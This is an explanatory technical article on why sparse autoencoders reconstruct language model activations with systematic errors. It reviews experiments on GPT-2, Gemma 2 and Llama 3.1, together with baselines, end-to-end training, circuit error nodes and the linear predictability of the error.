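# Why sparse autoencoders make systematic errors when reconstructing language model activations

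## What does a sparse autoencoder do, and what counts as a systematic error?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a language model as a sum of a few learned directions. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, train SAEs because the raw state is a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning. Many of the learned directions, however, match something a person can name. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) gives Arabic text and citations in scientific papers as early examples.

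The sum never equals the original state exactly. The difference between the two is the reconstruction error, and it is unlike random noise in three ways. Different SAEs have large errors on the same kinds of text, a simple formula predicts part of the error from the original state, and the error often changes the language model's output more than random noise of the same size would. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which differ on whether better training could remove the error.

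### Activations, features and superposition

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has one activation, which is a vector (an ordered list of numbers). *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied three open models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations each have fewer than 5,000 entries.

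Many SAEs work on the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds two vectors. One comes from the layer's attention sublayer, which carries information between tokens, and the other from its MLP sublayer, which processes each token separately. The residual stream after layer 20 is thus the one after layer 19 plus two new vectors. Whatever a layer adds stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it.

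SAEs rest on the hope that this sum has readable parts. A feature is a property that the language model itself represents, such as the text being in French. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and the activation is the sum of those directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature:

x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

Here x is the activation, wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is that feature's strength on the current token. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of word vectors, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" equals the vector for "queen".

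*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) follows a 2024 essay by Lewis Smith in separating a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, but if only part of an activation is a sum of feature directions, an SAE has to approximate the rest or leave it out.

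A space with a few thousand dimensions has only that many mutually perpendicular directions, and a model that can write about both chemistry and cooking plausibly needs far more features than that. The superposition hypothesis of Elhage and colleagues is that models store more features than they have dimensions by giving them almost perpendicular directions. Because these directions overlap slightly, one active feature looks like faint traces of others, which is called interference. Interference stays low if features are sparse, meaning absent from most tokens. In one of their experiments, a small network had to represent five features in two dimensions. It stored only the two most important features when all five were always active, but stored more than two, with some interference, when they were sparse.

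*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example of the trade. Two features, each either present (1) or absent (0), share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. If only one is present, h is 1 or −1, which identifies the feature. If both are present, h is 0, the same as when neither is. If each feature occurs independently on 1% of tokens, both occur together on average once in 10,000 tokens. A decoder that sets negative values to zero then recovers about 99% of each feature's variance, while a purely linear decoder recovers at most half.

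Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that if at most k of n features are active at once, on the order of k² log n dimensions are enough to read out every feature linearly to a fixed accuracy. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. With no restriction on the decoding method, about k log(n/k) dimensions are enough. The proof shows that this many features can be stored, but whether trained models store that many is an empirical question.

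### The encoder, the decoder and the training loss

An SAE's task is to recover the strengths and directions from activations alone, without labels. It has two parts:

z = σ(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder subtracts an offset b from the activation, multiplies the result by a matrix E, adds another offset c, and applies a nonlinear function σ that sets most entries to zero. This gives the code z. The decoder multiplies the code by a matrix D and adds b back, which gives the approximation x̂. Each entry of z is a latent, and the matching column of D is that latent's direction. The columns together form the dictionary, and the number of columns is its width. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4.

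Each latent is only a candidate for a feature, so an SAE's width (its number of latents) may differ from the number of features it represents. Several latents may split one feature among them, and one latent may cover several features. Some latents also become "dead", meaning they stop activating permanently during training. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they did nothing to prevent it, compared with 7% in their 16-million-latent SAE, which they trained with preventive measures.

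Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following loss small, on average, over a large collection of activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. S(z) penalizes codes that are not sparse, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The two terms conflict because more active latents generally allow a closer approximation. Minimizing either term alone would not be very useful. Without any limit on sparsity, a wide enough SAE could copy the activation without explaining it. Gao and colleagues also point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could give every activation its own latent, which would be perfectly sparse and accurate but of no interest.

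Four designs recur in the research on SAE errors. They differ mainly in σ and S.

- ReLU with an L1 penalty: σ replaces negative values with zero, and S is the sum of the latent strengths. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, object that this penalises the size of active latents as well as their number, which harms the reconstruction.
- TopK: σ keeps the K largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero. The number of active latents is then a direct choice, and the loss needs no sparsity penalty.
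- BatchTopK: σ keeps the N × K largest values across a batch of N tokens, so that K holds only on average. When Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80.
- JumpReLU: σ keeps a value at full size if it exceeds a threshold, which training sets separately for each latent, and otherwise replaces it with zero. S is the number of active latents.

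### Measuring the error

The reconstruction error on a token is the vector e = x − x̂. Its length means little without a yardstick, so researchers take the mean squared error over many tokens and divide it by the variance of the activations, which is the mean squared error they would get by always answering with the average activation x̄. The ratio is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² / mean of ‖x − x̄‖²

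Zero is a perfect reconstruction, and 1 is no better than the average.

An invented model has two-dimensional activations, and its activations on four tokens are (4, 0), (0, 4), (4, 2) and (0, 2). The SAE has two latents, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), no offsets, and a TopK rule with K = 1. It reproduces three of the activations exactly. On (4, 2) it can keep only the larger entry, so it returns (4, 0), leaving an error of (0, 2) with squared length 4. The mean squared error over the four tokens is therefore 1. The average activation is (2, 2), and the squared distances from it are 8, 8, 4 and 4, with a mean of 6. The FVU is the ratio of the two means, 1/6, or about 0.17. The width is 2, and L0, the average number of latents active on a token, is 1.

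In the example, the whole error falls on the one token that contains both features. Because FVU averages the error over tokens, it would be the same if every token had an error of squared length 1 in a random direction.

Nor does FVU measure what the error does to the language model. For that, researchers run the model, replace the activation with x̂ partway through, and compare its predictions of the next token with the original ones. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token that actually follows, averaged over many tokens, and the cross-entropy increase is how much it rises after the replacement. KL divergence compares the complete set of probabilities, P before the replacement and Q after it:

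KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t)), summed over all possible next tokens t

Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 before the replacement and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 after it. If the first token is the one that actually comes next, the cross-entropy loss does not change, but the KL divergence is about 0.04.

Many papers convert the cross-entropy increase into a percentage of "loss recovered", using the increase from setting the activation to zero as the baseline. This makes the SAE look better than it is, because zeroing the residual stream severely damages the model. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent SAE recovers 98.2% of the loss by this measure, but GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

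FVU can overstate or understate how much an SAE's errors affect the model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues review an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which an SAE used 593 latents for the region around one high-variance direction, although altering that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. They also review an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, which split the vector for a concept into a component with 6 to 7% of its variance and a remainder. Swapping the small component for that of another concept put the other concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. An SAE with a low FVU can therefore still miss something important to the model's output.

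### Three senses of "systematic"

*Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* (Anders and Bloom, 2024) proposed asking whether SAE errors are random, which could show whether SAEs need better training or rest on a wrong assumption. However, "not random" can mean three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For example, an error could be perfectly predictable but do no harm because it lies in a direction that later layers ignore.

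An error can be systematic in the sense that it recurs in the same contexts. Anders and Bloom found that SAEs for GPT-2 small trained only on 128-token passages had moderate errors up to that position in a text and steeply rising errors after it. Engels and colleagues found that large SAEs mostly do badly on the same tokens as small ones. For someone who monitors a model through its latents, recurring errors are worse than noise, because noise averages out over many tokens while a recurring error keeps hiding the same things. Using a wider SAE may not remove it. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs lose to simpler methods at detecting a concept the user can already name, and are most valuable for discovering concepts nobody specified in advance. Recurring errors are especially harmful for discovery, because a user who doesn't know what to look for can't notice that it is missing.

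An error can also be systematic in the sense that it is predictable from the activation. This is only informative if the predictor is simple, because a trained SAE is a fixed function and always produces the same error for the same activation. Engels and colleagues used a linear map, and called the part of the error that it predicts linear error and the rest nonlinear error. If a linear map can predict part of what the SAE left out, that part has structure that another design might capture. The map isn't needed to detect errors, since anyone who has the activation and the SAE can compute the error by subtraction.

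Finally, "systematic" can mean that the error harms the model more than random noise of equal size. Wes Gurnee reported this in 2024, though researchers dispute whether random noise is a fair comparison. The harm matters most to people who use latents to explain how a model reached an answer. Shi and colleagues describe work by Marks and colleagues that traced such explanations through networks of latents and kept the reconstruction error as a separate, uninterpreted part. Deleting that part from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the explanations depended on error that nobody had interpreted.

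### The candidate explanations

Seven explanations are in play, and several may be true of the same SAE.

- Unsuitable comparison: random noise is an unusually mild disturbance, and SAE errors look harmful only next to it.
- Missing rare features: the dictionary has no latent for features that seldom occur in the training data, so these absent features end up in the error whenever they do occur.
- Shrinkage: the training penalty favours small values, so latents with the right direction come out too weak.
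- Mixed features: a tight limit on active latents leads training to merge features that tend to occur together, and the merged latent is wrong when only one of them is present.
- Weak encoder: the dictionary contains good directions, but one matrix multiplication and a threshold cannot find the best combination of them.
- Dense components: part of the activation is present on most tokens or needs many directions at once, and a code with few active latents cannot hold it.
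- Curved features: the values of some features lie on a curve or surface, called a feature manifold, which a few straight directions can only approximate.

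## Do reconstruction errors disturb the model more than random errors of the same size?

Reconstruction errors in the residual stream of GPT-2 small disturb the model about 2 to 4.5 times as much as random errors of the same size, if the random errors are equally likely to point in any direction. Most of this gap disappears when the random errors resemble differences between real activations, although how much remains varies by layer.

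### Gurnee's experiment

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee tested SAEs that Joseph Bloom had trained on GPT-2 small, a language model whose residual-stream activations have 768 entries. Each SAE had 32 latents per entry, or 24,576 in all. Gurnee ran the model on about 2 million tokens, in 16,000 passages of 128 tokens, and replaced the activation x at one layer with the SAE's output x̂. For comparison, he replaced x with a random substitute at the same distance:

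x_random = x + ‖x − x̂‖u

Here u is a vector of length 1 in a random direction. Such noise is isotropic, meaning that every direction is equally likely. Both substitutes have the same squared error, so they also have the same FVU.

The SAE outputs changed the model's predictions more than random errors of the same size did. The KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times higher, depending on the layer, and the cross-entropy increase was 2 to 4 times higher. The whole distribution of KL values shifted upwards, so a few extreme tokens did not cause the difference. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee had expected a smaller effect there, because an attention output is one of many vectors added to the residual stream, whereas replacing the residual stream replaces everything that earlier layers have added.

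SAE outputs also tend to be shorter than the original activations because of shrinkage, so Gurnee tested whether the difference in length caused the harm. When he changed the length of x to that of x̂ but kept its direction, the KL divergence was almost zero. When he gave x̂ the length of x, the KL divergence rose slightly. The harm therefore came from the direction of the SAE output.

SAE errors might also do more damage because errors on neighbouring tokens reinforce each other, while independent random errors do not. To test this, Gurnee replaced the activation on token 32 alone in 16,000 passages and followed the effect over the next 16 tokens. The KL divergences were lower for every kind of substitute, but on token 32 the SAE output still produced more than twice the divergence of the random substitute. The same was true on token 33, except at layer 11.

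Results for individual tokens vary widely around the average. For individual tokens at position 48, Gurnee drew 500 random substitutes at layer 6 and compared their KL divergences with that of the SAE output. Many SAE outputs had about the same KL divergence as a typical random substitute, and many others had a much higher one.

Gurnee found no simple rule for which tokens had large gaps. The best predictor was the gap on the same token at other layers. The correlation between a token's frequency and its gap was about zero, although the tokens with the largest average gaps looked rare. Averages over a few occurrences are unreliable, so rare tokens appear at both extremes. The near-zero correlation is evidence against the idea that SAEs simply do badly on rare tokens, but SAEs could still be missing rare features, because a rare feature can occur on a common word.

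Gurnee left the cause open and listed several hypotheses:

- Isotropic noise is a bad baseline, because real activations do not spread evenly over all directions.
- Some features are active on most tokens, such as a token's position in the text, or occur in large groups. A mention of Central Park, for example, may also activate features for New York City, New York State and the United States. The sparsity penalty leaves some of these out.
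- Some features are not directions at all, so the SAE has trouble reconstructing them.
- The SAEs had too little training.
- The SAEs had the same width and roughly the same L0 at every layer, although layers probably differ in how many features they hold.
- GPT-2 is unusual, and other models would behave differently.

### Is isotropic noise a fair comparison?

Gurnee illustrated the first hypothesis with an imaginary space of 1,000 dimensions, in which activations occupy only 500 and the model mostly ignores the rest. Isotropic noise has half of its squared length in the ignored dimensions. An SAE error is the difference between a real activation and a sum of directions learned from real activations, so it probably stays mostly within the 500 dimensions that activations occupy.

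For small errors, a standard approximation makes this precise:

KL ≈ ½ eᵀFe

The Fisher information matrix F measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to changes in each direction. Averaged over isotropic errors of length ε in d dimensions, the formula gives ε² tr(F)/2d, where tr(F)/d is the average sensitivity over all directions. If the predictions are equally sensitive to k of the d dimensions and unaffected by the others, an error confined to those k does d/k times as much damage as isotropic noise of the same size. In Gurnee's hypothetical space the ratio is 2. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, a ratio of 2.2 would require k to be about 350, and a ratio of 4.5 about 170. Real sensitivity varies by degree, but the calculation shows that the gap could arise without any flaw specific to SAEs.

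Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) found in *Features that Make a Difference* that the effect of a perturbation can vary by up to three orders of magnitude depending on its direction, and that the perturbation's length correlates only weakly with the change in the model's loss.

A fairer comparison needs noise that varies in the same directions as real activations do. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, built it as follows:

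1. They took the mean and covariance matrix of the real activations at a layer. The covariance matrix records how much the activations vary in each direction and which entries vary together.
2. They drew two artificial activations from a normal distribution with this mean and covariance.
3. They subtracted one from the other and scaled the result to length 1.
4. They multiplied this direction by the length of the SAE error, added it to the original activation, and measured the KL divergence.

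They call this a covariance-matched mixture. For a second baseline, the real mixture, they replaced the two artificial activations with two real ones, sampled from about 2 million tokens. If activations are sums of feature directions, the difference between two of them is also such a sum:

x₁ − x₂ ≈ Σ [fᵢ(x₁) − fᵢ(x₂)] wᵢ

The subtraction cancels any constant offset. It also avoids a flaw in an earlier baseline by Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024), which moved the original activation x towards another activation y. The direction y − x contains −x, so moving along it weakens every feature that is active on the token. Lee and Heimersheim found that such directions disturb the model more than mixtures do, so comparing SAE errors with them would have made the errors look too mild.

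Lee and Heimersheim reproduced Gurnee's gap with isotropic noise. With either mixture, the random substitutes disturbed the model much more, generally about as much as the SAE outputs did. At layer 6, SAEs with a range of L0 values had almost the same average KL divergence as the covariance-matched mixture. The agreement varied considerably at other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim did not explain why.

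This is good evidence that most of Gurnee's gap came from the baseline. Substituting the SAE output still worsens the model's predictions exactly as much as before. At layer 6, an SAE error does about as much damage as moving the activation the same distance along the difference between two unrelated activations. These effects match on average but may still vary from token to token. Lee and Heimersheim note that the pattern was less clear in the individual curves they examined, and Gurnee's 500-sample test had found some SAE outputs that were much worse than others.

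Matching the covariance may also not be enough. Olmo and colleagues found that, from layer 3 onwards, GPT-2's loss changes significantly more steeply along differences between real activations than along covariance-matched random directions. Lee and Heimersheim saw little difference between their two mixtures at layer 6, but they measured KL divergence after a substantial displacement, while Olmo and colleagues measured the slope of the loss at the starting point. The real mixture is the safer baseline because it doesn't assume that activations follow a normal distribution.

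### Has anyone repeated the test on newer models?

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Gurnee's comparison on a model from 2025 or 2026. An early partial replication used the attention and MLP outputs of the first two layers of two small models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M. Its random substitutes had the same angle to the original activation as the SAE reconstructions, rather than the same distance from it. At GPT-2's first attention layer, the result was the opposite of Gurnee's, with a KL divergence of about 2.6 for random noise and 0.46 for the SAE. The person who ran the replication suggested that SAE errors may disturb the model less than random noise when the error is large, and more when it is small.

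Gurnee recommended that researchers report the KL divergence of same-size random noise alongside that of the SAE. SAEBench, a suite of tests for SAEs, instead uses the same baseline as "loss recovered", setting the activation to zero, as *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) describes:

KL score = 1 − KL(original‖SAE) / KL(original‖zero)

Suppose zeroing the activations gives a KL divergence of 10 and replacing them with the SAE's reconstruction gives 0.2. The score is then 0.98, whether random noise of the same size as the SAE error would have given a divergence of 0.05 or 0.2. So we can't tell from a high score on a recent model whether Gurnee's gap exists there.

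### Could harmful errors be a good sign?

A reader of Gurnee's results argued that they might count in favour of SAEs. On this view, later layers measure how far an activation extends along particular directions. Superposition adds some interference from other features to each measurement, so the model must suppress small disturbances, for instance by treating anything below a threshold as zero. A random error is almost perpendicular to every direction that matters, so it changes each measurement a little and the threshold removes most of the change. An error along a few feature directions changes a few measurements enough that some of them cross the threshold.

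In 768 dimensions, a random error of length 10 typically has a component of about 0.36 (10/√768) along any given direction. An error of the same length that lies entirely along one feature direction changes that feature's measurement by 10. If an SAE had found the right directions but assigned them slightly wrong strengths, its errors would lie along feature directions and would disturb the model more than random errors of the same size.

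Heimersheim and Mendel had found behaviour that fits such a threshold. They perturbed real activations near the start of GPT-2 small in random directions, rotating each activation while keeping its length fixed. The predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40°, and then changed quickly. They call this flat region around a real activation an activation plateau. When they started instead from artificial activations with a realistic mean and covariance, the predictions began to change immediately. They also reported that the plateau was shorter in the direction of other real activations, but Heimersheim later became less confident in this result because those directions contained the flaw that he and Lee had identified. The flaw does not affect the evidence for plateaus, because that experiment used the same kind of random direction from both starting points.

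Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, tested whether activations assembled from SAE latents have plateaus too. They replaced the latents active on a token with others that occur about equally often, and in a more careful version also preserved the angles between the strongest latent and the rest. Both kinds of artificial activation had weaker plateaus than real ones. The SAE's reconstruction error accounted for little of the difference, which suggests that the artificial activations had weaker plateaus because they lacked the relationships among latents found in real ones.

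The reader acknowledged that this argument assumes an SAE gets the directions right and only the strengths wrong, whereas a real SAE may get both wrong. Gurnee replied that if the argument were right, SAE outputs would always be much worse than the random substitutes, but many in the 500-sample test were not. Another reader suggested that SAEs leave out some features, and Gurnee thought something like this was probably happening. An omitted feature also produces an error along a direction that the model uses, so we cannot tell from a large KL divergence whether the SAE found that direction or missed it.

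The reader also proposed disturbing the latents slightly, without changing how many are active, to see whether this harms the model more than random noise does. Lee and Heimersheim ran a similar test by pushing activations along the directions of inactive latents. These directions all had more effect than isotropic noise. Some had more effect than the covariance-matched mixture and others had less, depending on the type of SAE and its L0. Latents from SAEs with a lower L0 had more effect.

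Sensitivity along an SAE's directions is weak evidence that the SAE has found the model's own features, because realistic noise can produce just as much sensitivity. The usual quality measures don't establish that it has found them either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions whose directions or activation patterns were random or had to stay close to random. These versions scored 0.79 for reconstruction, compared with 0.85 for fully trained SAEs, and 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90.

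### Training on the model's predictions

If some errors matter much more than others of the same size, an SAE could learn to avoid the ones that matter. The usual loss gives it no reason to, because it charges the same price for every error of a given length. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, therefore removed the squared error from the loss and put the KL divergence in its place:

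L = KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖z‖₁

Here y is the model's prediction without the SAE, ŷ is its prediction with the SAE, and the second term is the usual L1 penalty with weight φ. During training, each output of this SAE, called an end-to-end SAE, runs through the model's remaining layers, whose weights stay fixed.

Such an SAE might produce the right predictions through computations that the original model doesn't perform. So Braun and colleagues also trained a version with an added penalty on the squared differences between the original and altered activations at all later layers. The results below are for layer 6 of GPT-2 small, with SAEs chosen so that they damage the predictions by similar amounts. The last column gives a lower bound on the squared error, as a share of the activation's squared length. This bound follows from the average output length, because an output with 31% of the original length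 must differ from the original by at least 69% of that length.

| Training loss | L0 | Cross-entropy increase | Output length / original length | Squared error, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error (standard) | 69.4 | 0.145 | 0.92 | 1% |
| KL divergence | 27.5 | 0.144 | 0.31 | 48% |
| KL divergence and later layers | 36.8 | 0.125 | 0.56 | 19% |

The end-to-end SAE needed fewer than half as many active latents as the standard SAE. At a given L0, both new types increased cross-entropy less than 45% as much as the standard SAE did. But their squared error was far larger, and they took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train. Much of the squared error is harmless because GPT-2 rescales activations before each sublayer uses them, which partly corrects for outputs that are too short. However, the outputs' directions were also less accurate than the standard SAE's.

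These results confirm that squared error does not always reflect how much a reconstruction damages the predictions. The standard SAE used 593 latents for the high-variance direction that barely affects the output, while the version with later-layer penalties used two. The version with penalties reproduced that component poorly after the first token (a correlation of 0.26 with the original).

A low KL divergence does not guarantee that an SAE represents the model faithfully, though. When Braun and colleagues changed the random seed, end-to-end SAEs trained without the later-layer penalty learned quite different directions. Their outputs also produced very different activations in later layers than the original activations did. The penalty largely fixed both problems. When Lee and Heimersheim extended the errors of both end-to-end types beyond their actual length, the KL divergence stayed low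 and then rose sharply at a length of around 50. For standard SAEs, it stayed close to the KL divergence caused by covariance-matched noise. End-to-end training evidently placed the errors in directions that barely affect the model's output until the errors grow large enough.

In a milder change, Olmo and colleagues kept the squared error in the SAE's training loss but altered the TopK rule so that it also favours latents with a large estimated effect on the language model's loss. At a given L0, these SAEs raised the language model's loss slightly less than ordinary TopK SAEs did, with a similar squared error.

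The output measure matters too. *ScopeSAE* (2026) presents an SAE that has a higher squared error than a TopK SAE and about 4.5 times its KL divergence, yet the model predicts the actual next token better with this SAE's reconstructions than with the original activations. The paper attributes this to the SAE dropping parts of the activation that are irrelevant to the prediction, and argues that the high KL divergence is no sign of a bad reconstruction. That is reasonable if the goal is accurate prediction. If the goal is to explain what the original model does, KL divergence still matters because it measures how much the reconstructions change the model's predictions, including changes that improve them.

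### Error terms in circuits

A circuit is a set of model components that together account for some behaviour. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from SAE latents in Pythia-70M and included the reconstruction error at each layer and token as a component called an error node. The errors made up 1 to 15% of the variance of the activations.

Their main task was choosing the right verb form, such as "is" after "The teacher" and "are" after "The teachers". They scored a circuit C by its faithfulness:

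F(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

m measures how strongly the model favors one verb form over the other, and M is the complete model. For m(C), every component outside the circuit C is set to its average value over the dataset. For m(∅), all components are set to their averages. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the complete model.

Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas a circuit of individual neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. But an error node is an entire vector and can carry much more information than a neuron, so Marks and colleagues repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream caused the severe disruption mentioned earlier, while removing those in attention and MLP outputs did less harm. *RelP* (2025) found the same pattern with a different method of selecting circuits.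 Gurnee's gap was also larger in the residual stream. However, the circuit experiments did not compare the errors with random vectors of equal length, so they cannot show that the errors are unusually disruptive for their size.

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found the same problem with cross-layer transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict MLP outputs from the residual stream and can write to several layers at once. They replaced all the MLP sublayers of an 18-layer model with a transcoder that had 10 million latents. The modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easy cases.

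To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the reconstruction error back at every layer and token as "error nodes" and hold the attention patterns fixed, so the output matches the model's exactly. These nodes affect later components, but the circuit doesn't explain where the errors came from. In one example, an obscured request for malware, almost all the nodes on the obscured words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused. The match is also exact only for the unaltered prompt. When they changed a component, the effects one layer later were similar in the circuit and in the real model (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew over subsequent layers.

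The errors' contribution is harder to establish. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a preliminary report from an AI Safety Camp project, repeated the verb experiment on Gemma 2 2B with sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", whose verb must agree with "girls". The researchers kept only sentences on which the model strongly preferred the correct form, because otherwise the denominator of the faithfulness formula can be close to zero. Replacing the residual-stream errors on the last token with their averages, in all but the final two layers, reduced faithfulness to 0.13. Restoring about 25 latents in layers 18 and 19 to their original values raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85.

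The errors in earlier layers may hold intermediate results from which the model computes those latents, and perhaps also ordinary features that the SAEs missed. A reader raised another possibility, that removing the errors leaves an activation unlike anything the later layers normally receive, so they malfunction. The researchers replied that transferring the errors from a sentence with a singular subject to one with a plural subject, or the reverse, pushes the model towards the verb form that fits the first sentence. Unfamiliar input alone would not explain a push in that direction, so at least some of the error carries information about the sentence it came from.

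## How much of the error can be predicted from the activation?

Engels and colleagues found that in SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, a linear function of the activation predicts 70 to 95% of how much the error's size varies between tokens. A linear map also predicts 15 to 72% of the error vector, depending on the SAE. They suggest that the predictable part consists mostly of features the SAE has not learned and of dense components. The measurements are hard to dispute, but they don't confirm this explanation, because errors with other causes can be just as predictable.

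### Predicting the size of the error

Engels and colleagues used two public collections of SAEs. Gemma Scope covers Gemma 2 2B and 9B with JumpReLU SAEs of many widths and L0 values, and Llama Scope covers Llama 3.1 8B with TopK SAEs that keep 50 latents. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and discarded the first 200 tokens of each, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. That left about 247,000 activations. They fitted each regression on 150,000 of these and tested it on the other 97,000. They report accuracy as R², the share of the variance that a prediction accounts for.

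The first regression predicts the squared length of the error:

‖e‖² ≈ p·x + p₀

The vector p has one weight for each entry of the activation, and p₀ is a constant. Engels and colleagues report an R² of 0.70 to 0.95 for all combinations of model, layer, width and L0, although their layer-by-layer results show low values in the first few layers and a steep drop in the last few. Error size is generally less predictable for wider and sparser SAEs.

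In Gemma 2 9B, the full activation predicted the error's size significantly better than each of four simpler properties did: the token's identity, the number of active latents, the activation's length and the language model's loss. The exception was the first few layers, where token identity did better.

Some SAEs fail mainly on long activations. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) describes an SAE whose reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the originals on the quarter of tokens with the longest activations. A second, independently trained SAE failed in the same way. In such an SAE, the error's size would be predictable simply from the activation's length. The comparison in Gemma 2 9B suggests that length is not the main reason the error's size is predictable there.

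Absent features would explain the result well. Suppose that the error is a sum of absent features whose directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other and to all learned features. Its squared length is then the sum of the squared strengths:

‖e‖² = Σ fᵢ²

If each absent feature is either off or on at a fixed strength sᵢ, then fᵢ² = sᵢfᵢ, and the squared length becomes a linear function of the strengths. A probe that adds up the absent features' directions, each multiplied by its sᵢ, predicts it perfectly. If the strengths vary, the prediction gets worse. For strengths that follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1, the correlation between the best prediction and the truth is about 0.90. (Engels and colleagues give 0.73, but their formula works out to 6/√44, which is 0.90.)

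Real feature directions overlap, so Engels and colleagues checked the argument on SAE outputs, whose component directions are known. They trained a probe to predict the squared length of x̂ from x̂ itself. The probe's weight along each latent's direction approximately equalled that latent's average strength, as the argument implies.

The probe would also work if the error had nothing to do with absent features, as long as the activation showed which texts are hard to reconstruct. For example, if an SAE reconstructed computer code poorly for any reason, a probe that detected code would predict large errors.

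### Linear and nonlinear error

The second regression predicts the whole error vector, using a matrix B and a constant vector b₀:

linear error = Bx + b₀

nonlinear error = e − (Bx + b₀)

B and b₀ minimize the average squared length of the nonlinear error. In the four-token example from the first section, the SAE makes an error only on the token (4, 2). The best linear prediction of the error's second coordinate is 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 1.5.

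| Activation | SAE output | Error | Linear error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| (0, 4) | (0, 4) | (0, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| (4, 2) | (4, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 1.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | (0, −0.5) | (0, 0.5) |

The map predicts two thirds of the variance in the error. The SAE reconstructs three of the tokens perfectly, yet each of them still has a linear error and a nonlinear error, which cancel exactly. The two parts therefore come from a regression over many tokens, and neither has to correspond to a separate fault on any one token.

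In the real SAEs, the R² for predicting the error vector ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 and fell as either width or L0 increased. But the size of the error became more predictable as L0 increased.

Engels and colleagues summarise the vector result as "about half" of the error. Shi and colleagues point out that the R² is an average over the coordinates of the error vector, so it need not equal the predictable share of the vector's total variance. Suppose one coordinate has a variance of 9 and an R² of 0.9, and another has a variance of 1 and an R² of 0.1. The average R² is 0.5, but the map predicts 82% of the total variance. If the two R² values were swapped, the average would still be 0.5, but the map would predict 18% of the total variance.

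Scores based on total variance have their own weakness, because a single direction can dominate them. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few extremely large activation entries put most of the variance along one direction. Their SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B left only 0.04% of the total variance unexplained but 33% of the variance outside that direction. If w is the dominant direction's share of the variance and the SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, then

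FVU outside the direction ≈ total FVU / (1 − w)

Averaging over coordinates gives no extra weight to a few huge entries. Discarding the start of each passage probably helps too, at least for Llama 3.1 8B. Delisle and Tan found that leaving out just the first token reduced the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in that model.

### Does nonlinear error set a floor?

To see how much of the activation remains unexplained after both the SAE and the linear map have done their work, Engels and colleagues added the linear error back to the SAE output:

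nonlinear FVU = 1 − R²(x, x̂ + Bx + b₀)

In the four-token example, the ordinary FVU is 1/6 and the nonlinear FVU is 1/24.

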